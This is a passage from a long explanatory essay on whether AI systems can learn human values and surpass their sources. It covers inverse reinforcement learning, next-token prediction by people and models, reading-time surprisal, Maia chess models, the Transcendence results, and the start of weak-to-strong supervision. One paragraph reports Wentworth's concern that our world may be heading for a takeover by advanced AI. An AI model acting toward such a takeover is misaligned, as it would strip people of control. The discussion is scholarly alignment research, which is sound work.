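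So with written commentary, the builders no longer have to classify every action as a value or an error, but they have to decide whose classifications to trust. This is progress where people agree. For example, people will offer more for a product after hearing a high but unrelated number, which is called *anchoring*. Almost everyone regards this as a bias, and a model that has read about it can predict that judgment.

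Armstrong varies the example to show what this agreement depends on. In one version, the buyer's offer changes in response to the seller's compliments or insults instead of the irrelevant number. In another, the same exchange will be broadcast to the world. The offer depends on something other than the product in both versions, but Armstrong would call the public one perfectly rational and the private one something between rational and mistaken. We call behaviour a mistake when it responds to something that we think shouldn't matter. A reader of the post added that someone who enjoyed anchoring might rationally pay for it, as people pay for other pleasures.

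In a novel situation, people may not have decided yet what should matter. If the son who merged with his mother gives half his savings to her sister, he may have made a mistake or he may have inherited a wish from his mother. The authors wrote plenty about generosity and grief, but they have no convention for judging this case. Written commentary is therefore most useful for familiar mistakes, and even a superhuman learner can use it only for cases that the authors' conventions cover.

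### Asking people and looking inside them

Asking questions adds nothing if the learner already has the complete table, because the table contains the answers. Real learners have only a small part of it, so a well-chosen question can reveal more than years of observation. Asking the dieter whether she would take a pill that removed her craving for cake tells us something that watching her eat seven slices doesn't. Researchers can also ask about situations nobody has faced, and about earlier answers, such as whether an expression of regret was genuine. They still have to assume that the answers are reliable, and if answers change with the order of the questions, they can't all be reliable.

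Information about the brain might help more. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. She calls, which ends the hand, and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confident manner that he has the tens. She makes the same move in both cases, even though she wants opposite outcomes. If we could read the program in her head, we might see whether she was judging from the cards or from Bob's manner.

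This works only if we know what the parts of the program represent. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong separates three levels of knowledge: how an agent behaves, how its internal algorithm works, and what each component means. We can know the algorithm without knowing which component to label "preferences". He would narrow the choice with further assumptions, for instance that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting indicate anger. In his optimistic scenario, a few such assumptions let a learning algorithm work out the rest. In his pessimistic one, preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that even extensive examples aren't enough. Which scenario is right is partly an empirical question, and a more capable learner might succeed with fewer examples.

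### Modest assumptions about rationality

Researchers in IRL already knew of two other ambiguities, and both are easier to deal with. The first is harmless, because doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. The second is that two different reward functions may make the same actions best in one environment, but an observer can often tell them apart by watching a rational person in other environments. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity can remain even after the observer has watched the person in every environment, because the observer doesn't know how rational the person is. Practical methods rely on assumptions to deal with it.

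Rawat and Rust compare IRL with a branch of economics that also infers preferences from sequences of choices. Researchers in both fields assume that people maximise expected reward, but even then, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The assumption does let them make predictions about situations without close precedent. For example, Denmark has long had very high taxes on new cars, with too little variation to show the effect of a cut. Economists used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then simulated other tax rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax would benefit most citizens, raise revenue and reduce emissions. This is a small-scale example of generalising to a novel situation, though the simulation can't confirm the underlying assumption that people maximise expected reward.

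Other researchers assume that people are less than fully rational. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model people as planning a little, acting, then planning again. Their system can infer a person's goal even from actions that fail to reach it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires only a stated limit on how far each person's behaviour can fall short of the best. Its method finds every reward function consistent with each person's limit and keeps those that fit everyone.

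Suppose the dieter wants the same dessert every evening, and takes cake on seven evenings out of ten and fruit on the other three. If we assume she errs at most four times, she must want cake, because wanting fruit would mean seven errors. If we allow eight errors, she might want either. Now suppose she has a sister who wants the same dessert, takes cake only once in ten evenings, and errs at most four times. If we still allow the dieter eight errors, both sisters must want fruit. If we allow each of them only four, no shared preference fits, so the data can show that a set of limits is wrong. But several sets of limits may fit the data and imply different values, and the data can't show which set is right.

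Modest assumptions therefore seem enough for many ordinary purposes. They are harder to justify in novel situations, because how often a person chooses the wrong dessert or route is weak evidence of how often she would be wrong about merging.

### Values that follow from other values

Even if a learner could separate a person's values from her mistakes, it would have evidence only about things she had encountered or mentioned. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls predicting how she values everything else the *value generalization problem*. He thinks it is solvable because people value most things for the sake of other things. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight, because the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy. Similarly, someone who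 sees a woman getting a flu vaccination can infer that she doesn't want flu, and then predict her attitude to other ways of avoiding it.

De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is how much the person values the outcome for its own sake. Each Impact term is the difference that o makes to the expected value of some other outcome xᵢ, according to the person's own beliefs. Suppose that a smoker gives smoking a value of 5 for its own sake and lung disease a value of −100, and that she believes smoking raises her risk of the disease by one percentage point. Then V = 5 − 1 = 4, and she approves of smoking. If the true increase is 20 points, the same formula with corrected beliefs gives 5 − 20 = −15.

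The first figure is her current judgement, and the second is an estimate of what she would think if she knew more. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which of them a machine should serve. A superhuman learner should be good at producing both, since it would know more than she does about what her actions lead to. But he also argues that the problem gets worse as systems become more capable, because a system that can bring about more outcomes needs accurate values for more of them.

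Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to the formula, because the formula assumes that people derive their values from their beliefs in a roughly rational way. That assumption is much easier to accept for scorpions than for anchoring. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether a reward function can represent human values at all, because some values may be incommensurable and people construct their preferences.

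The formula can also predict only so much about novel outcomes. For merging, a learner could work out the effects on the son's grief, his marriage and the sister's privacy, and add them up. If the authors would also object to blurring the line between two people regardless of those effects, that objection belongs in r(o), which the formula takes as given. The learner would have to find it in their writing about other things, or ask them.

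## Predicting the next word better than people can

A learner that looks for people's values in their writing first has to learn to predict the writing. It can seem that such a learner will never be more capable than the authors, because it only copies what they wrote. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that this is a mistake, because predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its family of language models.)

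### Why predicting can be harder than writing

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Suppose the author picks 97 and 89, multiplies them, and writes "8,633, 97, 89". The predictor's task is to guess the number after 8,633. If it can only narrow the answer to two-digit primes, it has 21 candidates, and giving them equal probability results in a penalty of about 3.0. If it can factorise 8,633, it can narrow the answer to 97 or 89, which reduces the penalty to 0.69. The author needed one multiplication, but a predictor that tries each prime in turn needs 24 divisions. Training therefore rewards factorising, a skill the author never used. If the primes had 300 digits, the author's laptop could still multiply them instantly, but no publicly known method would let the predictor recover them in a lifetime.

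The example depends on the order of the numbers, because if the factors came first, the predictor would only have to multiply them. Tom Shlomi, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, pointed out that texts often describe an outcome before the events that led to it.

Yudkowsky used the example of factorising large numbers to show that predicting a text can call for more ability than its author had, though he didn't expect GPT models to manage that task. A scientist who writes up an experiment copies the result from a notebook, while a predictor would have to work out how the experiment went. A model can also predict that a tired dieter will give in to cake without being weak-willed itself, just as an actress can play a careless person without being careless. Yudkowsky concluded that a GPT model's task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if such models ended up thinking the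 way people do.

### Reasoning like people or about them

In a reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that a predictor could in the limit become much smarter than a person. But he thought the training penalty alone doesn't determine how a model gets its abilities. A model might work out what will happen and use this to predict what a person would write. Or it might predict each step of a person's reasoning and reach correct conclusions because those steps are good.

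Christiano suggested comparing two ways of using a model to forecast how a news story turns out. The model can predict the outcome directly, or it can predict what a person would write while thinking the story through step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. He expected each method to be better in some ways, and he expected AI to transform the world well before copying human reasoning stopped helping. Until then, he regarded the matter as an empirical question.

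He also doubted that we can learn much about an imperfect predictor from the difficulty of perfect prediction. If you played rock paper scissors and could see your opponent's move in advance, but only in encrypted form, perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Winning a third of the time would not show that you could break it.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected to the comparison between predicting text and being human. Human brains also try to predict what their senses will report, and that task has no upper limit either. A friend of his, for example, had to predict the output of an enormous detector while helping to analyse the particle collisions that revealed the Higgs boson. Kulveit thought the important differences between people and models were the data they receive, how they are built, and how they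 use limited computing power. The way to predict a person's systematic errors with the least computing power is often to run something like the process that causes them. Predicting random errors would be more like predicting lottery numbers, which isn't worth the computing power when resources are limited. On this view, a model may think like a person about some things and very differently about others. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't meant to compare the two tasks in the abstract, only to rebut the claim that a system can't become smarter than the text it learns from.

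How a model makes its predictions matters most in novel situations. Suppose people recoil from the son's merging with his dying mother because they imagine being him. A model that goes through similar steps has a good chance of predicting their reaction to a variant that nobody has written about, while one that relies on how such stories are usually worded may fail when the wording changes. The two could do equally well on familiar text, so low penalties in training wouldn't distinguish them. Developers now also reward models for solving mathematics and programming problems correctly, which favours steps that work, whether or not a person would take them.

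### A guessing game between people and models

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, tested whether models had already overtaken people at predicting the next token. Sixty people played an online game in which they guessed each token in passages from web pages and then saw the right answer. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same material. GPT-Neo-125M, more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, also beat every player. Practice made little difference, since the seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

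This test counts only the best guess, but a model's training penalty depends on the probability it gave to the right token. People can't assign probabilities to 50,000 tokens, so the experimenters ran a second game with 54 players. Each player saw a passage and two tokens, one from the original text and one from a small model, and estimated the probability that the first token was the real one by choosing from 11 options between 1% and 99%.

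These comparisons are enough to recover a probability for the right token y after a passage c:

h(y|c) = 1 / Σₓ [h(x|c) / h(y|c)]

Here h is the person's probability and the sum runs over every possible token x, including y. If there were only three tokens, and a person thought the right one twice as likely as each of the others, the sum would be 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, so the right token's probability would be ½. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the sum from a sample of tokens, then calculated *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely options that would leave a predictor just as unsure. By this measure, people did worse than GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers).

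The second result is rougher than the first. It rests on 1,640 comparisons about 120 tokens and on the assumption that all players share the same probabilities. The scoring penalised people heavily for misjudging how confident they should be, and some players found it hard to understand. In the first game, people may have struggled with tokens that aren't whole words. The gap shrank considerably when the experimenters counted only whole words, but this also removed rare names, which models predict well, and they couldn't tell how much each change contributed.

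According to *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), the models' advantage may partly reflect how much general knowledge they can store, and a good next-token predictor may still be poor at planning. Shlegeris and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why people wrote more coherently than GPT-2 but predicted worse: a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all of them. The experiment is good evidence that a program trained on human text can predict it better than people can. It is much weaker evidence that the program understands the authors better than people do, because it can gain a lot of accuracy by knowing which surname usually follows which first name.

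### Larger models and the speed of reading

Psychologists had hoped to use language models to study how people read. They measure how unexpected a word is by its *surprisal*:

S(wₜ) = −log₂ P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

P is the probability of the word wₜ given the words before it. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 has about 10 bits. Surprisal is also the penalty a model receives in training, apart from the base of the logarithm. The theory is that people take longer over words they don't expect, so a model whose probabilities match readers' expectations should help predict how long they spend on each word.

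For some years, models that predicted text better also fit reading times better. Then Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. They used data from 181 people who pressed a key to reveal each word of ten stories, and from ten people whose eye movements were recorded as they read newspaper editorials. They first predicted reading times from simple facts such as a word's length and position, then measured how much adding a model's surprisal improved the prediction. In each family the smallest model improved the prediction most, and larger models improved it less even though they predicted the text better. Five of the six trends were statistically significant.

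The larger models made their biggest errors in predicting reading times at names, other nouns and adjectives. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" a probability close to one, so the word's surprisal is close to zero, but people still slow down at names. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (Oh, Yue and Schuler, 2024) found that the effect was strongest in the rarest fifth of words. It also found that learning rarer words during training at first improved the models' fit to human reading, but later made it worse, as the models began to predict those words too well. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) put the turning point at about two billion tokens of training text.

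### Checks and rival explanations

The larger models might have memorised the test passages. To check this, Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, trained three new models on text that shared no run of more than 11 tokens with any passage. The larger models still fitted all five sets of reading times worse than the smaller ones did. The experiment also corrected an error in some earlier work. In many models a token includes the space before a word but not the one after it, so the token for "car" may also be the start of "carpet". Without a correction, the probabilities of different words can add up to more than one. The pattern held after the correction, and *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports the same pattern in brain scans.

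*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) proposed a different explanation. A *bigram* model predicts each word from the single word before it, using counts from a large collection of text. Word frequencies and bigrams generally matched reading times better than models that counted longer sequences. Neural models also tended to match reading times best at the stage of training when their predictions most resembled those based on such simple counts. A plausible reason is that a reader's eyes usually leave a word within a quarter of a second, before the brain has finished working out how the word fits the sentence. The time spent on a word may therefore depend mostly on shallow expectations, even if the reader later understands the passage deeply.

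If this explanation is right, the decline in fit has little to do with how well larger models represent human thought. Similarly, an expert on a novelist's plots may be no better than a novice at predicting how fast the novelist types.

Newer evidence shows that the decline isn't universal. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained models of five sizes on the same Chinese text and compared them with readers of three kinds of writing. The table shows how much each model's surprisal improved predictions of total reading time, measured by the gain in log-likelihood. The numbers can be compared within a row but not between rows, which use different amounts of reading data.

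| Text | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models were consistently better models of readers for the novel, but eventually became worse for the news reports and encyclopedia-style passages. For the latter two, the models that stayed closer to simple word counts fitted better, as Michaelov and Levy would expect, but the novel doesn't fit that account so well. Genre alone can't explain the difference either, because larger models did worse with English readers of an Agatha Christie novel. Larger models are worse models of readers for most of the English data that researchers have tested, but not in every case.

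### Predicting the text or predicting the reader

A model's surprisal is based on its predictions about text, and nobody trained these models to predict reading times. Psychologists used the models' predictions as a stand-in for readers' expectations, which worked until the models predicted the next word much better than readers did.

Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, give the example of a sentence that begins "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". The next word is "Tupelo", but many readers don't know that. Suppose that only 20% of readers would guess it. A model that gives "Tupelo" a probability of 0.98 gets a penalty of only 0.02 when scored on the text. If we instead score the model on readers' guesses, counting only whether each reader says "Tupelo" or something else, the same probability gets an average penalty of about 3.1.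 The best probability is then 0.2, with an average penalty of about 0.5. A model could know where Elvis was born and still learn to give "Tupelo" a probability of 0.2 if it were trained to predict readers' guesses.

Oh and Linzen mostly want to remove the models' advantages. By the age of 12, an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words, whereas Llama 3, a model from Meta, learned from as many as 15 trillion. Models can also recall the exact words of a passage from many pages earlier. Oh and Linzen suggest training on less text, making models forget earlier words, and erasing facts that most people don't know. In several experiments, weakening models' access to earlier words improved their fit to reading times. Oh and Linzen also cite a finding that some training on biology and physics textbooks helped models match readers with expertise in those subjects, but too much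 made the match worse.

Doing a task better than people is different from modelling how people do it, and developers can train a learner for either, as they have in chess. To model people, they can weaken the learner or train a capable one on what people do. Greater ability may help with the second approach, since newer base models match human behaviour better than older ones even though they are also better at predicting text.

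A learner could make a similar mistake about values, although moral judgement is very different from reading speed. Suppose most people oppose merging because they think it would erase the mother's memories, and a superhuman learner knows that it wouldn't. To predict their current judgement, the learner has to reason from their false belief, as it would with the smoker who underestimates her risk of lung disease. If it reasons from what it knows instead, it will overestimate how accepting they are. A learner that knows more has more chances to make this mistake, but a more able learner should also be better at distinguishing what people think now from what they would think if they knew more.

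### A world that none of the authors has lived in

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has raised a problem that remains even if a model imitates its authors extremely well. Some researchers had hoped to get useful work from a language model by asking it to continue a document supposedly written in 2050, in a stable world where researchers had plenty of time. Wentworth objected that a document from such a world differs from one in which a present-day author imagines it. All of the training text, including the science fiction, comes from our world.

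He allowed that a model might extrapolate to a later date, because its training text comes from many years. But he thought that if our world is heading for a takeover by advanced AI, the model couldn't learn how people write in a world without that prospect, because all its training text would come from ours.

Suppose people's approval of some practice is a + b × year + c × s, where s is 1 in a world with superhuman systems and 0 otherwise. The authors wrote in many different years, and that variation provides evidence about b. But if s was 0 for all of them, every value of c fits their text equally well, and more text from the same world wouldn't make c identifiable.

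One reader replied that models learn to infer a document's context from its opening, and that a careful enough prompt could get a model to treat the imagined world as real and work out what would follow. Wentworth disagreed. He thought a prompt would work only if it specified a simulation of people in that world, and that nobody could write such a prompt without first solving the original problem by other means.

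The equation may make the problem look harder than it is, because it represents the effect of superhuman systems as a single unknown number. An engineer can predict how a new bridge will behave under a load no bridge has carried, because she knows how steel and concrete behave. Similarly, a model might predict how people would react to superhuman systems from what it knows about trust, envy, habit and dependence. Some relevant cases already exist, since programs outdo people at particular tasks. How far this helps depends on whether the model has learned the causes of people's judgements or only the patterns in what they write, the question Christiano left open.

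Suppose a superhuman system decides who gets a hospital bed in a town. Deaths have fallen by a third, but no doctor can follow the system's reasons. Someone asks a model whether people would approve. If the question is what today's authors would say if they heard this description, Wentworth's objection is weak. Novels about all-knowing machines and essays about doctors who won't explain themselves are good evidence because they record how people today react to such ideas. A more capable learner should make better use of them.

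The same novels and essays could mislead a model about what the townspeople would say after twenty years. Their writers may have imagined resentment where the residents would feel relief, or failed to imagine that a generation of doctors would stop learning how to make the decision. A model could write letters and newspapers for the town and infer the residents' opinions from them, but then it would be treating its own guesses as evidence. If each page had a 1% chance of introducing an error that later pages built on, a hundred pages would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. A capable model might notice and correct some of these errors, most easily the contradictions, but a mistaken account of how the residents came to feel about the system could be consistent and so harder to spot.

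## Predicting and surpassing human chess players

In chess, researchers can measure both how well a program plays and how well it predicts weaker players. Engines (programs that play chess) have been stronger than any human since about 2005. The website Lichess has recorded over a billion games between people, with a rating for each player. The average rating there is about 1500, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins roughly three games in four. Most positions in the middle of a game have never occurred before, so a program can't predict a move by looking up what someone else played there.

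### Why strong engines predicted people badly

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues gave chess programs positions from Lichess games and counted how often each program chose the move the player had made. They sorted players into nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900, and took about 500,000 positions from each. They left out each player's first five moves, which people often memorise, and moves made with under 30 seconds left on the clock.

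The experimenters first tested two engines. Stockfish, which searches through possible continuations and scores the resulting positions, matched people's moves between 33% and 41% of the time. Leela, which uses a neural network that learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46%. The experimenters then trained nine networks of Leela's general type, called Maia, each on 12 million human games from one rating band. Maia was trained to predict the player's next move, whereas Leela was trained to win. Maia's accuracy ranged from 46% to 53%, and every Maia model predicted moves more accurately than every version of both engines in all nine bands.

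People usually weaken a chess engine by limiting how far ahead it searches, which makes Stockfish easier to beat but didn't make it a good model of weak players. Every version matched the moves of players rated 1900 more often than those of players rated 1100. Versions that searched to depths of 11 and 15 predicted moves almost equally well, though they differed a lot in strength. Stopping Leela's training early didn't work either, and one version matched about 40% of moves in every rating band. Each Maia model, by contrast, was most accurate for players close to the rating band it had learned from.

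An engine picks the move it rates best, so it matches a person only when the person finds the same move, which strong players do more often. People's mistakes tend to have causes that a shallow search doesn't reproduce. A beginner may recapture a queen instantly and overlook a bishop in the far corner, while even a heavily restricted engine will include the bishop in its calculations. More search can also make predictions worse, because it adds consequences that the player never considered. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues added a small search to Maia, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

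Predicting a person's moves also takes information that playing well does not. A perfect player needs little more than the current position, but Maia's accuracy at predicting human moves rose by about 3 points when it was also given the last six moves by each side. People form plans and stick to them, even bad ones, so their earlier moves help predict their next one.

### Maia-2 and Maia-3

Separate models for each rating band gave erratic predictions. They might predict that players rated 1300 would handle a position correctly, players rated 1400 would blunder, and players rated 1500 would get it right again. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained a single network on 9.1 billion positions and gave it both players' ratings. Its predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original Maia models.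 The table shows how often each program predicted the move that people made.

| Rating of the players | Stockfish (depth 15) | Strongest Leela | Maia trained on 1100s | Maia trained on 1900s | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1600 | 37% | 40% | 51% | 49% | 52% |
| 1600 to 2000 | 40% | 44% | 49% | 52% | 54% |
| Over 2000 | 45% | 48% | 46% | 53% | 54% |

The strongest Leela predicted the best players better than a Maia model trained on weak ones. So human data isn't enough to predict players well if it comes from people who play very differently from them.

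No program could match close to 100% of human moves, because even the same player doesn't always make the same move in the same position. But in *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report that their Maia-3 matched 57.1% of moves in a set of 884,049 positions, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. Some of this gap may be because Maia-3 learned from fast games like those in the test, and Maia-2 from slower ones. Monroe and colleagues also found that including seven earlier positions helped substantially. Maia-2 used only the current position, because Tang and colleagues thought that earlier moves mattered little.

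Larger versions of Maia-3 predicted human moves more accurately, with 55.4% accuracy at 5 million parameters, 56.6% at 23 million and 57.1% at 79 million. Maia-3 learns from the same kind of behaviour it has to predict, unlike the language models whose fit to reading times got worse with size. Monroe and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on Leela's games against itself. That network made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger, and Leela went on to beat Stockfish in several tournaments. The same design can therefore be used to predict human moves or to play stronger chess, although each use took a separately trained network.

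Search doesn't always make a model worse at predicting human moves. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a model that matched 55.7% of human moves without search and 55.9% with it. GPT-3.5, a general language model, matched 53.7% on the same positions, more than either Maia or Maia-2.

These results are good evidence that a superhuman level of play is compatible with accurate prediction of weaker players, provided somebody trains a system to predict them. They are weaker evidence about novel situations because, although the positions were new, the rules, the website and the aim of the game were the same as in training. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) comes closer to testing novel situations because it used games the players had never encountered. People who watched a match predicted the players' moves about as well as a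 computer model of quick, shallow reasoning did. This suggests that a model of how people think can help when there are no records of what they do, at least in a board game where everyone is trying to win.

### Playing better than the players in the training data

Maia copies people's mistakes along with their good moves. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) tests whether a program that only imitates people can play better than everyone it imitates. The researchers trained language models on Lichess games written out as text, without telling them the rules or showing them the board. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The first two reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data, but the third did not surpass the players it learned from.

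The result depended on how the experimenters chose moves from the model's predictions. A language model gives each possible move a probability p(y), and a setting called *temperature*, τ, controls how strongly the program favours the likeliest ones. In the usual formula, the probability of playing move y is

p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(x)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over every possible move x. At a temperature of 1, the program plays each move as often as it expects people to. As the temperature approaches 0, it always plays the likeliest move. Zhang and colleagues' models surpassed their sources only at low temperatures.

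Suppose three players face a position with one good move, and each finds it 40% of the time. Otherwise, Ana loses a knight, Ben loses a rook and Carla allows checkmate. A model that has learned from all three gives the good move a probability of 40% and each blunder 20%. At a temperature of 1, it plays no better than they do. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so the good move gets 0.16 / (0.16 + 3 × 0.04), or 57%. Near 0, the model almost always plays the good move, though each player usually blunders.

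Now suppose that Ben makes the same mistake as Ana, or that all three do. The table shows how often the model finds the good move in each case.

| Temperature | Three different mistakes | Two players share a mistake | All three share a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 44% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 48% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 50% | 0% |

A low temperature works like a majority vote. It removes mistakes that differ between players, but makes mistakes more frequent when most players share them. When all three share a mistake, the model plays worse than any of them.

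Zhang and colleagues proved that in their setting, a model can't beat its best source at a temperature of 1, because its expected score is the average of its sources' scores. They also proved that at a lower temperature, a model can beat even a single source if that source usually knows the right answer and otherwise errs at random. In the chess experiment, the lowest temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players make reasonable moves most of the time and lose through occasional blunders.

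Zhang and colleagues suggested that the third model failed because a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player isn't just random slips. They measured how much people's moves varied in about 3,000 common positions and found that moves varied less in the data from stronger players. This fits their explanation, but stronger players' moves would also vary less simply because more of them find the best move. They don't claim that removing errors lets a model find solutions that no human expert could.

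### When the sources share their mistakes

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. When each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made up the rest independently, a model trained on 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the right answer was the most common.

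Abreu and colleagues point out that real people who know little about a subject often share misconceptions, so a vote among them may fail. A model can still do better than its sources if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a nurse is right about medicine 90% of the time and about law 50% of the time, and a lawyer is the reverse. Each averages 70% over both subjects. If each writes 80% of the time about their own subject, a model that copies the text is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the time, even at a temperature of 1. If they write equal amounts about both subjects, the model is right only 70% of the time.

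Abreu and colleagues also asked questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who employs a woman, and another might know which city that employer is in. A small language model learned nearly all the separate facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. Letting it write out the intermediate step raised this to over 60%. Combining what different people know is the ability most relevant to novel situations. For merging, a learner could combine what widows have written about grief, lawyers about consent and twins about being mistaken for each other.

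Shared errors can limit the accuracy of a vote among language models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but counting votes couldn't reliably identify it.

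Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, took majority votes over 16 answers to each of 150 competition-mathematics questions. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was often not among the 16. Further reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result. Writing and running a program corrected more answers than it made wrong, presumably because calculations and verbal arguments can go wrong in different ways.

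### Moral judgement has no checkmate

Some errors of moral judgement differ from one author to another. A man who has just quarrelled with his sister may write too harshly about sisters, while another excuses everything his sister does. A learner that gives the most common judgement across many authors would avoid most of these errors. It might apply the authors' standards more consistently than any of them does, without needing a deeper understanding of ethics.

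Averaging would also keep any prejudice that most authors share, and would remove the minority's doubts. Suppose the people of a town write thousands of letters saying that their servants don't mind rising at four, and the servants never learned to write. The servants know most about the question but have contributed nothing, so neither taking a vote nor favoring the better-informed writers would help. A more capable learner might still notice that the letters also complain of servants falling asleep at work, but it would then be making an inference from the evidence rather than averaging.

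In chess, researchers can find shared errors because they have a standard that doesn't depend on the players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues called a move a blunder if, by Stockfish's evaluation, it reduced the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They trained a network on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. It predicted with 72% accuracy whether a player was about to blunder, where guessing would give 50%. For positions that many people had faced, a similar network predicted with 77% accuracy whether more than a tenth of those people had blundered. People's chess mistakes are therefore partly shared and partly predictable, but the networks could learn to predict them only because Stockfish, a stronger player, had labelled them.

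There is no agreed way to score moral judgements as Stockfish scores chess moves. Zhang and colleagues define surpassing one's sources using a reward function that scores every answer, and they take that function as given in their theorems. Chess players usually want to win, but a father may deliberately leave his queen where his daughter can take it. Stockfish would classify the move as a blunder, and a model that plays the most common move wouldn't play it. Classifying it correctly requires knowing what the father wanted, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

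People may also disagree about values without anyone being in error. If 60% of the authors would forbid merging and 40% would allow it, a model at a temperature of 1 gives each answer about as often as they would. At a temperature near 0, its answer is always that merging should be forbidden. A low temperature improves a chess program's play, but here it would leave out the views of 40% of the people the model is supposed to represent. Predicting current judgement requires the whole distribution of answers.

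One could define a moral error as a judgement that its author would withdraw on reflection. A majority vote should then remove many of the errors that authors make through haste or temper, since these vary from person to person. It would not remove errors that most authors share now but would withdraw on reflection. A learner trained on one weak supervisor's labels has even less information for detecting errors, because it can't compare that supervisor's consistent mistakes with anyone else's answers.

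## Strong models trained on weak models' labels

A learner can outperform the only supervisor it has to copy if it has knowledge of its own. Suppose a child sorts photographs of birds and puts some young gulls among the ducks. An adult who knows birds, given only these piles, might see what the child was trying to do and sort the photographs better. People who grade a superhuman learner's answers about values would be in the child's position.

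*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) tested whether a strong model trained on a weak model's labels would reproduce the weak model's mistakes or use its own greater ability. There was no broadly superhuman system for people to grade at the time, so the team used small language models in place of people.

### Measuring what the student recovers

For each comparison, the experimenters trained three models. A small model, the weak supervisor, learned a task from correct labels and then labelled new examples, making some mistakes. A larger model, the student, learned the task only from those labels. Another copy of the larger model learned from correct labels, and its score gave a ceiling for the student's score.

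The main measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The fraction of the gap recovered is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it reaches its ceiling, the score it gets when trained on correct labels. In a side experiment on photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. A stronger network scored 63.7% when trained on correct labels and 60.7% when trained on AlexNet's, so it recovered (60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6), or about 58% of the gap. A still stronger network scored higher with AlexNet's labels, at 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so it recovered only 42% of its gap.

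### Language tasks, chess puzzles and human preferences

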